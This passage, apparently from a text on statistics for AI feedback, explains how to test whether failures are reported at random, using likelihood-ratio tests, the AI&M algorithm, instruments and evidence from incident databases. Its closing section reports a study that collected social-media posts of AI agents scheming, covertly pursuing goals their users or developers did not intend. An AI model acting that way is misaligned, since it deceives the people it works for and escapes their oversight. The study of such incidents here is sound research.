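| Predicted failure verdicts | 300 | 300 |
| Predicted good verdicts | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Predicted silences | 997,000 | 997,000 |
| Unreported failures | 99,700 | 21,400 |

The likelihood ratio between the two models is exactly 1. Criteria that penalize complicated models can't distinguish between them either, because each has two free parameters once the reporting ratio is fixed. The first model's exact fit is not evidence for CAR, because a CAR model would have fitted the data exactly however users had behaved.

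*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) proves that replacing a model's predictions for the missing values once produces a MAR model only if the replacement leaves the distribution of true values unchanged. Suppose we start with the model that has a 2.2% failure rate and replace its prediction for silent outputs with that overall rate. The overall rate then rises from 2.17% to 2.20%, so CAR still doesn't hold. Repeating the step is the EM algorithm again, and each round closes only 0.3% of the remaining gap to 10%.

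When each case yields either a verdict or no report, a model can share both the observed frequencies and the distribution of true values with a MAR model only if it is itself MAR. With several kinds of incomplete observation, a model that violates MAR can match a MAR model in both respects, so an investigator who wrongly assumed MAR could still get the right answer.

Molenberghs and colleagues apply their result to a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the vote on independence from Yugoslavia. Many respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether they favored independence or would attend the vote. Staying home counted as a no, so they estimated the share who would attend and vote yes. That share ranged from 69.4% if every "don't know" was counted as a no to 90.4% if every one was counted as a yes.

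Nine models of the missing answers in a survey of Slovenian voters gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of them reproduced the observed answers exactly but made different predictions about the missing ones. The MAR counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%, close to the 88.5% share in the actual vote. They had to agree with each other because the four original models all fit the observed answers exactly. Molenberghs and colleagues take the result as support for using MAR in the main analysis, but the evidence for MAR comes from the vote, which worked like an audit of the survey. That evidence concerns Slovenian voters rather than missing data in general.

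An investigator can test CAR if she also restricts the true values, because the model is then no longer saturated. One such restriction comes from the reminder experiment, where random assignment made the groups' true failure rates equal, apart from chance.

### An assumption that reports can refute

Data can refute some assumptions about reporting. In *Testing of coarsening mechanisms*, Plass, Cattaneo and colleagues compare CAR with subgroup independence, under which the chance of a verdict can depend on the true value but not on the group. In the running example, coding and casual users would report failures equally often and comment on good outputs equally often, though both groups could comment more on failures than on good outputs. CAR within groups instead allows rates to differ between coding and casual users, but not between failures and good outputs in the same group.

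The running data contradict subgroup independence. Per 10,000 outputs, the numbers of verdicts were:

| | Casual | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Failure verdicts | 1.1 | 20 |
| Good verdicts | 21 | 80 |

If both groups report failures at the same rate, the higher number of failure verdicts on coding means coding fails more often. Coding then has fewer good outputs per 10,000, so it should receive fewer good verdicts, but it receives nearly four times as many. Solving the equations gives casual outputs a failure rate of about −20%, which is impossible. CAR within groups fits the same counts exactly, with failure rates of 5% and 20%.

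Plass and colleagues use data from a German survey that asked people whether their income was below €1,000. Of 518 people who did not receive a certain unemployment benefit, 38 said yes, 385 said no and 95 gave no usable answer. Among 87 recipients, the numbers were 36, 42 and 9. If we assume CAR within each group, the estimated low-income share among non-recipients is 38/423, or 9%. The estimate lies inside the worst-case range of 7% to 26%, as a CAR estimate always does.

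Subgroup independence implies that people with low incomes withheld their answer with a probability of −4%, which is impossible. But the violation is small and could easily be due to chance. Under the assumption, the best fit with valid probabilities makes the data 0.93 times as likely as the best fit without the assumption, which Plass and colleagues describe as slight evidence against subgroup independence.

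Subgroup independence may be false even if it passes the test. Suppose coding users had given 160 good verdicts instead of 800, and all other verdict counts had stayed the same. Subgroup independence would then fit the counts exactly, with failure rates of 1.4% for casual outputs and 25% for coding. But CAR within groups would also fit exactly, with rates of 5% and 56%. The overall failure rate would be 3.8% under subgroup independence and 10.1% under CAR within groups, and we could not tell from the counts which was right.

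Adding groups makes the test of subgroup independence stricter. In *On the testability of coarsening assumptions* (2017), Plass and colleagues compare the number of unknowns with the number of observed shares that can vary freely. Three groups with verdicts and silence have six such shares. Subgroup independence has five unknowns: a failure rate for each group and two reporting probabilities that all groups share. It can therefore fail to fit the data even when its estimates all lie between 0 and 1. CAR within groups has six unknowns, a failure rate and a verdict rate for each group, and always fits.

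Rejecting subgroup independence doesn't support CAR either, since a reporting ratio of 5 within both groups fits the running data just as well.

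## When coarsening at random conflicts with a parametric model

CAR can always fit the reports under a saturated model, because the model allows every distribution of true values. A parametric model allows only some distributions, and it may exclude all those under which CAR would fit. The reports are then evidence against the combination of CAR and the model. Jaeger shows how this can happen with just four categories and 13 observations.

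### Two features and 13 observations

Jaeger's example has two yes-or-no features, A and B. Here, A can mean that a piece of AI-written code runs, and B that its method is correct. The model's two parameters are a, the share of code that runs, and b, the chance that A and B are either both true or both false. The model assumes that b is the same whether or not the code runs.

| | Correct method | Incorrect method |
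|---|---|---|
| Runs | ab | a(1 − b) |
| Broken | (1 − a)(1 − b) | (1 − a)b |

Thirteen users comment, most of them on only one feature. Six say the code runs, three say the method is correct, three say it is incorrect, and one says the code is both broken and incorrect.

These counts are the same as in the previous section's tutorial example, with the categories renamed. A saturated CAR model matched them exactly, with 7/14 of the code running and correct, 5/14 running and incorrect, and 2/14 broken and incorrect. In that distribution, the features agree for 7 in 12 pieces of running code but for all of the broken code. Jaeger's model excludes this distribution because b must have the same value for running and broken code.

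The face-value likelihood is

L_FV(a, b) = a⁶ × [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]³ × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]³ × (1 − a)b.

It peaks near a = 0.845 and b = 0.636, which makes about 15% of the code broken. To see whether CAR can reproduce the observed frequencies with these values, we can use the compatibility condition, under which the quotients m(U)/P(U) must add up to 1 for every category with positive probability. Code that runs and is correct could lead to the report "runs" or the report "correct", so its sum is

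(6/13)/0.845 + (3/13)/0.59 = 0.94.

The other three sums are also wrong. But a second pair of values, a = 9/13 and b = 1, satisfies the condition for weak CAR.

| Category | Sum at (0.845, 0.636) | Sum at (9/13, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, correct | 0.94 | 1 |
| Runs, incorrect | 1.11 | 1.42 (zero probability) |
| Broken, correct | 0.39 | 0.33 (zero probability) |
| Broken, incorrect | 1.35 | 1 |

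With b = 1, all running code is correct and all broken code is incorrect. The sum is 6/9 + 3/9 = 1 for the first category and 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 for the last. Weak CAR doesn't constrain the other two categories because they never occur. Strong CAR does, and the sum for one of them is 1.42, which is too high, so strong CAR can't reproduce the data at this point either.

Weak CAR therefore fits the data within this model, and strong CAR doesn't. Under strong CAR, the best estimate is the face-value one, that 15% of the code is broken, while under weak CAR it is 4/13, or 31%.

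The conflict with strong CAR shows up in the reports it predicts:

| Report | Observed | Best fit under strong CAR |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 5.9 |
| Correct | 3 | 3.6 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2.4 |
| Broken and incorrect | 1 | 0.7 |
| Any other report | 0 | 0.4 |

These differences are too small to matter in a sample of 13. The best fit without CAR makes the data only about 1.8 times as likely as the best fit with it. With 130 observations in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 280, and an investigator could reject strong CAR with some confidence.

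### Categories that may be impossible

Weak CAR selects b = 1 even though the face-value likelihood is lower there. The reason is the mechanism's part of the likelihood, which Jaeger puts at about 0.0001 for the first pair of values and 0.0003 for the second. More precisely:

| Values of a and b | Face-value likelihood | Mechanism part under weak CAR | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.845, 0.636 | 0.00050 | 0.00013 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
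| 9/13, 1 | 0.00033 | 0.00034 | 11.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

If b is 1, all running code is correct, so the reports "runs" and "incorrect" never apply to the same code. The investigator can then give "runs" a probability of 2/3 for running code and "incorrect" a probability of 3/4 for broken code. If even a little running code is incorrect, both reports apply to that code, and coarsening at random rules out these values because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

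The weak-CAR likelihood therefore jumps at b = 1. Lowering b to 0.9999 hardly changes the face-value likelihood but cuts the mechanism's part by almost two-thirds. An investigator who relies on weak CAR has to decide whether a category is impossible or just very rare, which she can't determine from a small sample. If she knows of a single running program with an incorrect method, weak CAR becomes as strict as strong CAR, and the data are evidence against both.

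In a saturated model, maximizing the face-value likelihood also maximizes the weak-CAR likelihood. Jaeger proves a weaker result for parametric models that are support-continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the parameters never makes a possible category impossible. Nearly all natural models have this property. In such a model, every local peak of the face-value likelihood is also a local peak of the weak-CAR likelihood, but the weak-CAR likelihood may be higher elsewhere. The point (0.845, 0.636) is one such peak, and software that climbs the face-value likelihood would stop there.

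Strong CAR avoids this problem, because its mechanism part is the same for all parameter values and the face-value estimate is always the best one. Jaeger warns against taking much comfort from this. If the face-value estimate could reproduce the observed frequencies under strong CAR, it would also have the highest possible likelihood under weak CAR, because any mechanism that satisfies strong CAR also satisfies weak CAR. A face-value estimate that falls short of that likelihood under weak CAR therefore can't reproduce the frequencies under strong CAR. So whenever an investigator needs strong CAR to defend a face-value estimate, her data already contradict strong CAR within her model.

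### A channel that reports only failures

In the earlier channel example, staff check every output in a reviewed channel, users of an ordinary channel report only failures, and outputs fail equally often in both channels. The best estimate of the failure rate is 20% without assuming CAR and 27.3% when assuming it. Jaeger calculates a mean log-likelihood per output of −1.1059 without the assumption and −1.1779 with it.

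The difference of 0.072 accumulates with each output. After 20 outputs in these proportions, the best explanation without CAR makes the data about 4 times as likely as the best one with CAR. After 100 outputs, it makes them about 1,300 times as likely. The predictions for 100 outputs show where CAR goes wrong:

| | Observed | Best fit with CAR |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed channel, failures | 10 | 13.6 |
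| Reviewed channel, good outputs | 40 | 36.4 |
| Ordinary channel, failure verdicts | 5 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary channel, good verdicts | 0 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary channel, silences | 45 | 45 |

A tenth of the ordinary outputs received a verdict, so under CAR a tenth of the good ones should have received one too, but nobody gave a good verdict in that channel. CAR could still fit the ordinary channel on its own if every output in it were a failure. The assumption of a common failure rate rules this out, because four-fifths of the reviewed outputs were good. The estimate of 27.3% is a compromise that predicts too many failures in the reviewed channel and some good verdicts in the ordinary one.

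This comparison is a likelihood-ratio test. The investigator divides the highest likelihood her model can reach with any reporting mechanism by the highest it can reach with a CAR mechanism. A large ratio is evidence against CAR if the model is right. Jaeger's rule is that an investigator cannot test CAR alone against its absence, but can sometimes test "CAR and the model" against "the model without CAR".

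The test can detect a violation of CAR only if the violation disturbs some pattern that the model predicts. Suppose two groups of outputs both fail 2.2% of the time, and users in both groups are five times as likely to comment on a failure as on a good output. Failures then make up about 10% of the verdicts in each group. A model that assumes CAR and a common failure rate of 10% fits these verdicts perfectly, and no amount of data would expose the error.

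### The AI&M algorithm

For the channels, Jaeger could work out by hand the best fit without assuming CAR. Larger problems need a search, and the number of possible reporting probabilities grows exponentially with the number of categories. His 37-variable network has about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ categories.

His AI&M algorithm (for "adjusting imputation and maximization") avoids searching through mechanisms. It searches through ways of filling in the data instead:

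1. Start with an estimate of the model's parameters.
2. Fill in the incomplete observations so that the completed data come as close as possible to the current estimate.
3. Fit the model to the completed data.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops improving.

In the channel example, suppose the search starts at the CAR estimate of 27.3%. The second step fills in the silent outputs so that 27.3% of the *whole* ordinary channel failed, or 13.6 of its 50 outputs. Users already reported five of those failures, so the step counts 8.6 of the silent outputs as failures. Adding the reviewed channel's 10 failures to the 13.6 gives 23.6 out of 100, or a new estimate of 23.6%. The next rounds give 21.8% and 20.9%, and the error halves each time as the estimate approaches 20%.

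The EM algorithm would stay at 27.3%. It assumes CAR, so it applies the current rate to the 45 silent outputs and then adds the five complaints to that count. AI&M counts the complaints toward the rate, which allows for users having reported failures and kept quiet about good outputs.

"Close" is measured by cross-entropy distance, which is how far one distribution is from another. Jaeger proves that an estimate's mean log-likelihood under the best possible mechanism equals the highest value any model could reach minus the distance from the estimate to the nearest completed data set. An estimate at zero distance is therefore a global maximum, though there may be others.

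He compared AI&M with EM by generating 100 incomplete data sets of 1,000 cases for each of several settings. AI&M started from the EM estimate each time. The table gives the average distance from the true distribution, so lower is better.

| Setting | Error of AI&M | Difference from EM |
|---|---|---|
| Channel example | 0.002 | −0.016 |
| 8 variables | 0.096 | −0.029 |
| 8 variables, each gap depends only on the missing value | 0.218 | +0.005 |
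| 8 variables, data missing at random | 0.028 | +0.017 |
| 37 variables | 0.334 | −0.010 |
| 37 variables with random probabilities | 1.016 | +0.168 |

AI&M usually did slightly better when the data were not missing at random, but the results varied widely. In the second row, the standard deviation of the difference was almost three times its average. The third row is the closest to AI feedback, where a verdict may depend on whether the output failed. For the 8-variable network, both methods did worst in this row. Jaeger had expected AI&M to struggle with this mechanism because it is particularly hard to identify.

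AI&M did much worse than EM in the last row, where the true distribution is spread fairly evenly over the categories. Jaeger suspects the cause is an approximation in his program that concentrates the completed data on only 10,000 categories and may bias the search toward estimates with many zero probabilities. He also warns that generating the gaps in other ways might change the results significantly.

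In *On Testing the Missing at Random Assumption*, Jaeger (2006) uses AI&M to compute the likelihood-ratio test for larger models. One model he considers is naive Bayes, which assumes that an item's features are independent once its class is known. For AI outputs, this could mean that length and topic are unrelated among failures and also among good outputs. On synthetic data, he found that the approximate ratio was a good indicator of whether the data were missing at random, relative to the assumed model. With real reports, however, an investigator doesn't know whether the model is right. Also, if AI&M stops short of the highest likelihood possible without assuming CAR, the ratio comes out too small and the test may miss a violation.

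### What a rejection rejects

A large likelihood ratio is evidence that CAR and the model are not both correct. In the running example, an investigator could reject the wrong one. Suppose CAR holds within the casual and coding groups, so their true failure rates are 5% and 20%, but the investigator believes both kinds of output fail equally often.

Her test will reject CAR. With a common failure rate, the best fit without CAR makes the verdicts more than 10³³ times as likely as the best fit with CAR. She would conclude that coding users are especially keen to report failures, when coding outputs actually fail more often. The ratio is so large only because there are thousands of verdicts, and she can't tell from it that the common failure rate was the false assumption.

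The test is more useful when the restriction comes from the design of a study. In the reminder experiment, random assignment gave both halves the same failure rate apart from chance, but failures made up 300 of 3,000 verdicts without the reminder and 800 of 13,000 with it. The likelihood ratio against CAR is about 150 billion. Since the company knows that the failure rates were equal, it can conclude that CAR is false, provided the verdicts are accurate and the outputs are independent.

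Without such a design, the investigator has to compare how much she trusts each assumption. In the channel example, she could keep CAR by giving up the common failure rate, but she would then have to believe that every output in the ordinary channel failed. Few people would accept that, especially if the form has no button for praise. With the casual and coding outputs, giving up the common rate only requires her to believe that coding is harder.

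### Testing with an instrument

An investigator who doesn't trust any restriction on the failures themselves can restrict the reporting mechanism instead. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) studies models that order the variables and let each gap depend only on earlier gaps and earlier observed values. It proves that the independence restrictions in such a model are always testable. The test checks whether later variables help predict an earlier gap, after weighting the cases to account for gaps in the later variables.

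For example, a company might record whether an output failed and then whether the user came back the next day. If returning users were more likely to have left a verdict, the model would be wrong. But the comparison leaves out the missing verdicts, so it can't detect that users are more likely to comment on failures if that tendency is unrelated to whether they return.

*Testing Missing at Random using Instrumental Variables* (Breunig, 2017) tests indirectly whether the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. The test requires an instrument, a variable that affects whether a value is missing only through the value itself. For AI feedback, the instrument could be which of two model versions produced the output. The company assigns versions at random and doesn't tell users which one they have. The versions fail at different rates, but a user who sees a failure is equally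 likely to report it whichever version produced it, and the same goes for good outputs.

The chance of a verdict on an output from a version with failure rate p is

p·r + (1 − p)·s = s + p·(r − s).

The two versions get verdicts at the same rate if and only if r equals s. Breunig proves this more generally. If the data are missing at random, then among cases with the same recorded features, the instrument doesn't help predict which values are missing. The converse also holds if the instrument carries enough information about the missing value. If the instrument were unrelated to failure, the verdict rates would be equal however users behaved.

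Suppose each version produces a million outputs, and users comment on 1.5% of failures and 0.28% of good outputs.

| | Newer version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (unknown to the company) | 2% | 6% |
| Failure verdicts | 300 | 900 |
| Good verdicts | 2,744 | 2,632 |
| All verdicts | 3,044 | 3,532 |

The gap of 488 verdicts is six times its standard error, so the company can reject CAR without knowing either failure rate.

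The condition on the instrument is the same as subgroup independence in the previous section, with the two versions as the groups. It provides enough equations to solve for the failure rates as well, and here they give exactly 2% and 6%. But the solution depends on the small difference between 2,744 and 2,632 good verdicts, and with ordinary sampling error the newer version's rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4.5%. Breunig similarly argues that instruments in general can produce valid estimates when MAR fails, but that those estimates may be very imprecise, so it is worth testing whether the simpler MAR methods are adequate.

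The test also wrongly rejects CAR if the instrument affects feedback in some other way. The newer version might be more polite and attract more praise, or its failures might be harder to notice. Either would change the number of verdicts for reasons unrelated to the difference between r and s.

In Breunig's simulations with 500 cases, the test wrongly rejected MAR about 5% of the time, as intended. When MAR was strongly violated, the test detected the violation in about 98% of samples with a strong instrument but in only 15% with a weak one.

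He then applied the test to 454 full-time employed men in a German survey, 8.6% of whom didn't state their income. He used each man's most recent income from earlier years as the instrument, assuming that past income affects willingness to answer only through current income. The test rejected MAR when he adjusted for how long each man had worked at his firm, but not when he adjusted for weekly working hours. He estimated that men with low incomes were less likely to answer. Correcting for this lowered the estimated average monthly income from €5,231 to €4,835.

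The two tests of the German data show how much the result can depend on the recorded features. Failing to reject MAR with working hours doesn't prove that MAR holds. *Missing at Random or Not* (2020) offers another test that computes two estimates of the same parameters and rejects MAR if they are too far apart.

### A weaker condition than missing at random

Morikawa and colleagues study a condition they call completion-invariant missingness, under which an investigator who wrongly assumes MAR still gets the right answer. For any possible true case and each set of variables she might observe together, there is a share of the cases with the same values of those variables for which she observes exactly that set. The condition requires these shares to add up to 1 over all the sets, for every possible true case.

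This condition has the same form as Jaeger's compatibility condition, but uses the true distribution instead of an estimated one. MAR implies it, because under MAR the shares are the actual probabilities of each kind of observation, which always add up to 1. The condition is weaker than MAR because it only requires the shares to add up to 1, so errors for different kinds of observation can cancel.

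Suppose a company logs the task for every output, sometimes logs whether the user edited the output, and sometimes gets a verdict. Half of the outputs fail, whatever the task and whether or not the user edited them. The table is based on an example from Morikawa and colleagues.

| What the company observes | Chance for a failure | Chance for a good output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, edits and verdict | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
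| Task and edits | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Task only | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

MAR fails because whether the company logs the edits depends on whether the output failed. But the averages add up to 1, so the weaker condition holds. The face-value estimate of 50% is correct for the outputs as a whole, though not for each group. Among outputs with a record of the task and edits but no verdict, 75% failed.

Morikawa and colleagues prove that whenever the condition holds, exactly one MAR mechanism gives the same observed data with the same true distribution. Methods designed for MAR therefore remain valid for the distribution as a whole, with the same precision.

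The weaker condition doesn't help when there are only verdicts and silence. A failure gets a verdict with probability r, and the overall share of silence is 1 − p·r − (1 − p)·s. The condition requires these to add up to 1:

r + 1 − p·r − (1 − p)·s = 1, which simplifies to (1 − p)·(r − s) = 0.

If any outputs are good, r must equal s, which is the CAR condition, because with only one kind of incomplete observation no second error can cancel the first.

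Even when observations can be incomplete in several ways, the condition often keeps the part of MAR that matters for estimating failures. Morikawa and colleagues prove that if a variable appears in only one kind of observation, the chance of that observation can't depend on the variable, given everything else observed with it. In the table, the company learns whether an output failed only when it has a verdict, so failures and good outputs are equally likely to get one. For the chance of a verdict to depend on failure, failure would have to appear in more than one kind of observation.

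They also propose a test of whether the weaker condition and a model fit the data together. The investigator fits the model by the face-value likelihood, uses it to fill in the missing values, and compares the completed data with the model's distribution. If both assumptions hold, the two should differ only by sampling error.

In the channel example, the fitted failure rate is 27.3%, so the investigator counts 27.3% of the 45 silent outputs as failures. With the five complaints, this makes 17.3 failures among the 50 ordinary outputs, or 34.5%, compared with 20% in the reviewed channel. The model predicts 27.3% in both. Fitting the model guarantees that the overall rate in the completed data is also 27.3%, so the conflict appears only when she compares the channels. Similarly, fitting a normal distribution guarantees that the averages and covariances of the completed data match the model.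 The test therefore uses a measure of distance that is zero only if the completed data and the model have identical distributions, and it refits the model to resampled data to judge how large a distance could arise by chance.

In simulations, the test was more sensitive to a wrong model than to the reporting problem. The table shows how often it rejected the two assumptions together at the 5% level.

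| What was wrong | 500 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-data condition, mild violations | 5–6% | 8–13% |
| Missing-data condition, stronger violations | 7–11% | 20–42% |
| Model: the data had heavier tails than a normal distribution | 62% | 100% |
| Model: the data were a mixture of normal distributions | 4% | 5% |

In the last two rows the gaps were completely random, so an investigator who took a rejection as evidence of selective reporting would have been wrong every time. She couldn't rely much on a pass either, because the test almost never detected the mixture and missed most of the violations in the first two rows.

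Some violations are undetectable even with unlimited data. Morikawa and colleagues give an example in which two normal distributions produce exactly the same observations, even though the gaps are completely random in one and violate their condition in the other. They prove that this cannot happen under a normal model if, for instance, every case has at least some fixed positive chance of being completely observed.

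For two blood measurements from 3,515 seriously ill hospital patients, many of whom lacked one or both, the test's distance was about eight times the 5% cutoff. Doctors may have ordered tests partly because of symptoms that the records don't fully capture, which would violate coarsening at random. The measurements may also not follow the assumed normal distribution. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

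## How the reporting of AI failures depends on the failure

Most public records of AI failures have neither a designed comparison nor a trustworthy model of the outputs, so investigators can't use them to test coarsening at random (CAR) formally. They can still study how reports reach those records. Incident databases and posts about misbehaving chatbots contain only failures, which rules out CAR unless every output fails. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that some failures are more likely to be reported than others, sometimes far more likely. That would violate the assumption of equal chances that Elkan and Noto made in their work on positive and unlabeled data.

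### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a failure to an entry in a public database as a funnel with six filters. The last column of the table gives an example of a failure that might drop out at each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | A failure that might drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | A subtle error in a fluent answer |
| Attribution | Someone recognizes that an AI system caused it | A loan refusal that looks like any other |
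| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | A conversation that the user deletes |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | A fault that a company keeps confidential |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A story in a small non-English newspaper |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A harm that builds up over years |

The reporting probability r is the product of six probabilities, one for each filter, of a failure passing that filter given that it passed the earlier ones. Small differences at each filter therefore multiply, so if subtle failures are half as likely as blatant ones to pass each filter, they are 1/64 as likely to end up in the database.

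Mengesha and colleagues judge which incidents are most likely to be reported, though they don't estimate the probabilities. They rank sudden, dramatic and novel harms highest when the people harmed are identifiable, speak English and have the resources to complain. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral. They rank lowest a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No one person has the means to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

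Severity raises a failure's chance of passing some filters more than others. A death may lead to a lawsuit or an official investigation, and both leave records that journalists can find. But severity makes little difference at the first two filters if the harm is spread thinly over many people or looks like something else. The credit-scoring model, for example, may do more total damage than the shocking answer and still be less likely to pass those two filters.

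Insurers can record a loss without attributing it to the AI that caused it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. An insurer could pay for damage done by an agent and file it as an ordinary cyber claim. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared industry database that combines public incidents with policyholders' private data, which would capture some losses that the news never reports.

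Novelty creates a different problem because its effect on coverage fades over time. Suppose a new kind of failure occurs 1,000 times in its first year and journalists cover one case in 100. Two years later it occurs 10,000 times a year, but editors have lost interest and cover one case in 1,000. The database gains ten entries in each of those years, even though the failure has become ten times as common.

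### Which victims appear in the databases

Unlike the aviation authorities, the founders of the AI Incident Database had no compulsory reports to draw on. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, rather than as a sample of all failures.

Most submissions also come from a small group of people. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. According to their correspondence with the database, most of these contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, so what they happen to read affects which failures the database contains.

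Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 incidents from this database and a similar one, AIAAIC. Most harmed someone other than the person using the system, such as the person depicted in a deepfake.

This could mean that generative AI mostly harms bystanders, or that harm to bystanders is easier to see. The target of a public deepfake has a reason to complain and something to show a reporter. A user who follows bad advice from a private chat may never learn that it was bad, and nobody else sees the chat. But selection by the press may not fully explain the pattern. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. It also relied on incident reports, but found that the great majority of incidents harmed the person using the system.

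Li and colleagues warn that the incidents they studied probably don't reflect the scope or frequency of real harms. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden". Harms that accumulate, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, rarely appear because there is no single event to report. When a report didn't say whether anyone had suffered harm, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to euthanize a dog, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. Their percentages therefore measure alleged or implied harm rather than confirmed injuries.

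### Newspaper reports and mandatory reports of self-driving incidents

To measure how selective a database is, an investigator needs a more complete record of the same failures. California's records of self-driving car collisions come close. Every company that tests self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must report how many miles its cars drove. Companies that fail to report face penalties.

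Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database had at most four new incidents in any month, whereas the DMV had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123. Press reports often arrive late, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

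They then sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phase depended on whether the count was high or low for that series and whether it was rising. The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is

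(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The paper calculates this over 85 months, although the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

Much of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the researchers put every such month in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never had that phase, because it included at least one collision every month. The phases could match only in the other 39 months, and they did so in 13 of them.

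A kappa of 0.062 shows that the database was a poor guide to *when* collisions became more or less common. It does not estimate how many collisions the database missed, because the researchers compared each series with its own average. A database that captured exactly a tenth of collisions every month would have risen and fallen with the DMV record and could have agreed with it closely. Conversely, two series can have the same average number of incidents but peak in different months.

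Even an unselective press could produce a weak correlation when it covers few collisions. Suppose the monthly number of collisions has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each collision has the same independent chance c of coverage. The correlation between all collisions and those covered is then

1/√[1 + (1 − c)·μ/(c·σ²)].

In an invented example where collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and a random 8% are covered, the expected correlation between the monthly counts is only 0.42. We therefore shouldn't expect a correlation near 1 from so few incidents. The observed correlation of 0.123 is even lower, perhaps because coverage is selective or the two sources don't record the same events.

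The database's self-driving category includes incidents outside California and some that weren't collisions, such as one about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The DMV records collisions whether or not the AI was at fault. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals rather than matching individual events, so their results don't show what share of California's collisions reached the database, or whether serious collisions were more likely to reach it.

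The clearest example of reporting changing independently of failures involves the self-driving car company Cruise. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise then suspended its operations, and its collisions in the DMV record fell to almost zero. But in the AI Incident Database, the average number of self-driving incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. Anyone relying on the database alone would have thought the danger was growing just after many of the cars had left the road. The rise is not statistically significant, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

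Abraham and colleagues believe that experts who read the individual reports can do better than a statistical program. They use the database alone to identify Cruise's expansion in California in 2022 and its exit in 2023, two of the most important changes in the DMV record. This is weak evidence for expert panels, because they already knew the history and didn't test a panel that lacked the DMV data. They also acknowledge that such reasoning detects changes in how much the cars drive, but not in how safely they drive.

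### Reports that arrive late

Some failures that seem unreported will be reported later. In the self-driving data, the mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a great deal, but the gap suggests that the delay depends on the type of failure.

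Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If 40% of incidents usually reach the database within two months, and it contains two incidents from two months ago, the estimated total for that month is 2/0.4 = 5.

This correction covers only failures that somebody will eventually report. A failure that nobody ever detects has no delay to measure, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The correction also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for failures that are becoming harder to notice.

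### Scheming incidents on X

Social media posts avoid some of the filters that news stories face. A user who sees an AI agent misbehave can post a screenshot within minutes, without persuading a journalist that it matters. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts on X to look for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers didn't intend. They also included related behavior that was only covert or only contrary to instructions.

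They searched for posts between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. They narrowed these down in stages:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
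| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 meant that a post contained clear evidence and that scheming-related behavior was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. A post could get this score even if the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

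The researchers compared scores from the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with those of two experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This supports the model's scoring of individual posts, but it doesn't show how many genuine incidents the cheaper model had already discarded or whether the screenshots were authentic.

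Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect substantial under-reporting for several reasons:

- Many users who see strange behavior don't post about it.
- Professional developers may have to keep their work confidential.
- Less technical users may not recognize that anything unusual has happened.
- Users of X are more likely than most people to work in technology or follow AI closely.

The sample therefore probably includes too many coding agents and too few chatbots in areas such as health care and education. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than in their data, but that only developers' internal records could show by how much. They also found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they collected, many of which were technical and caused little measurable harm.

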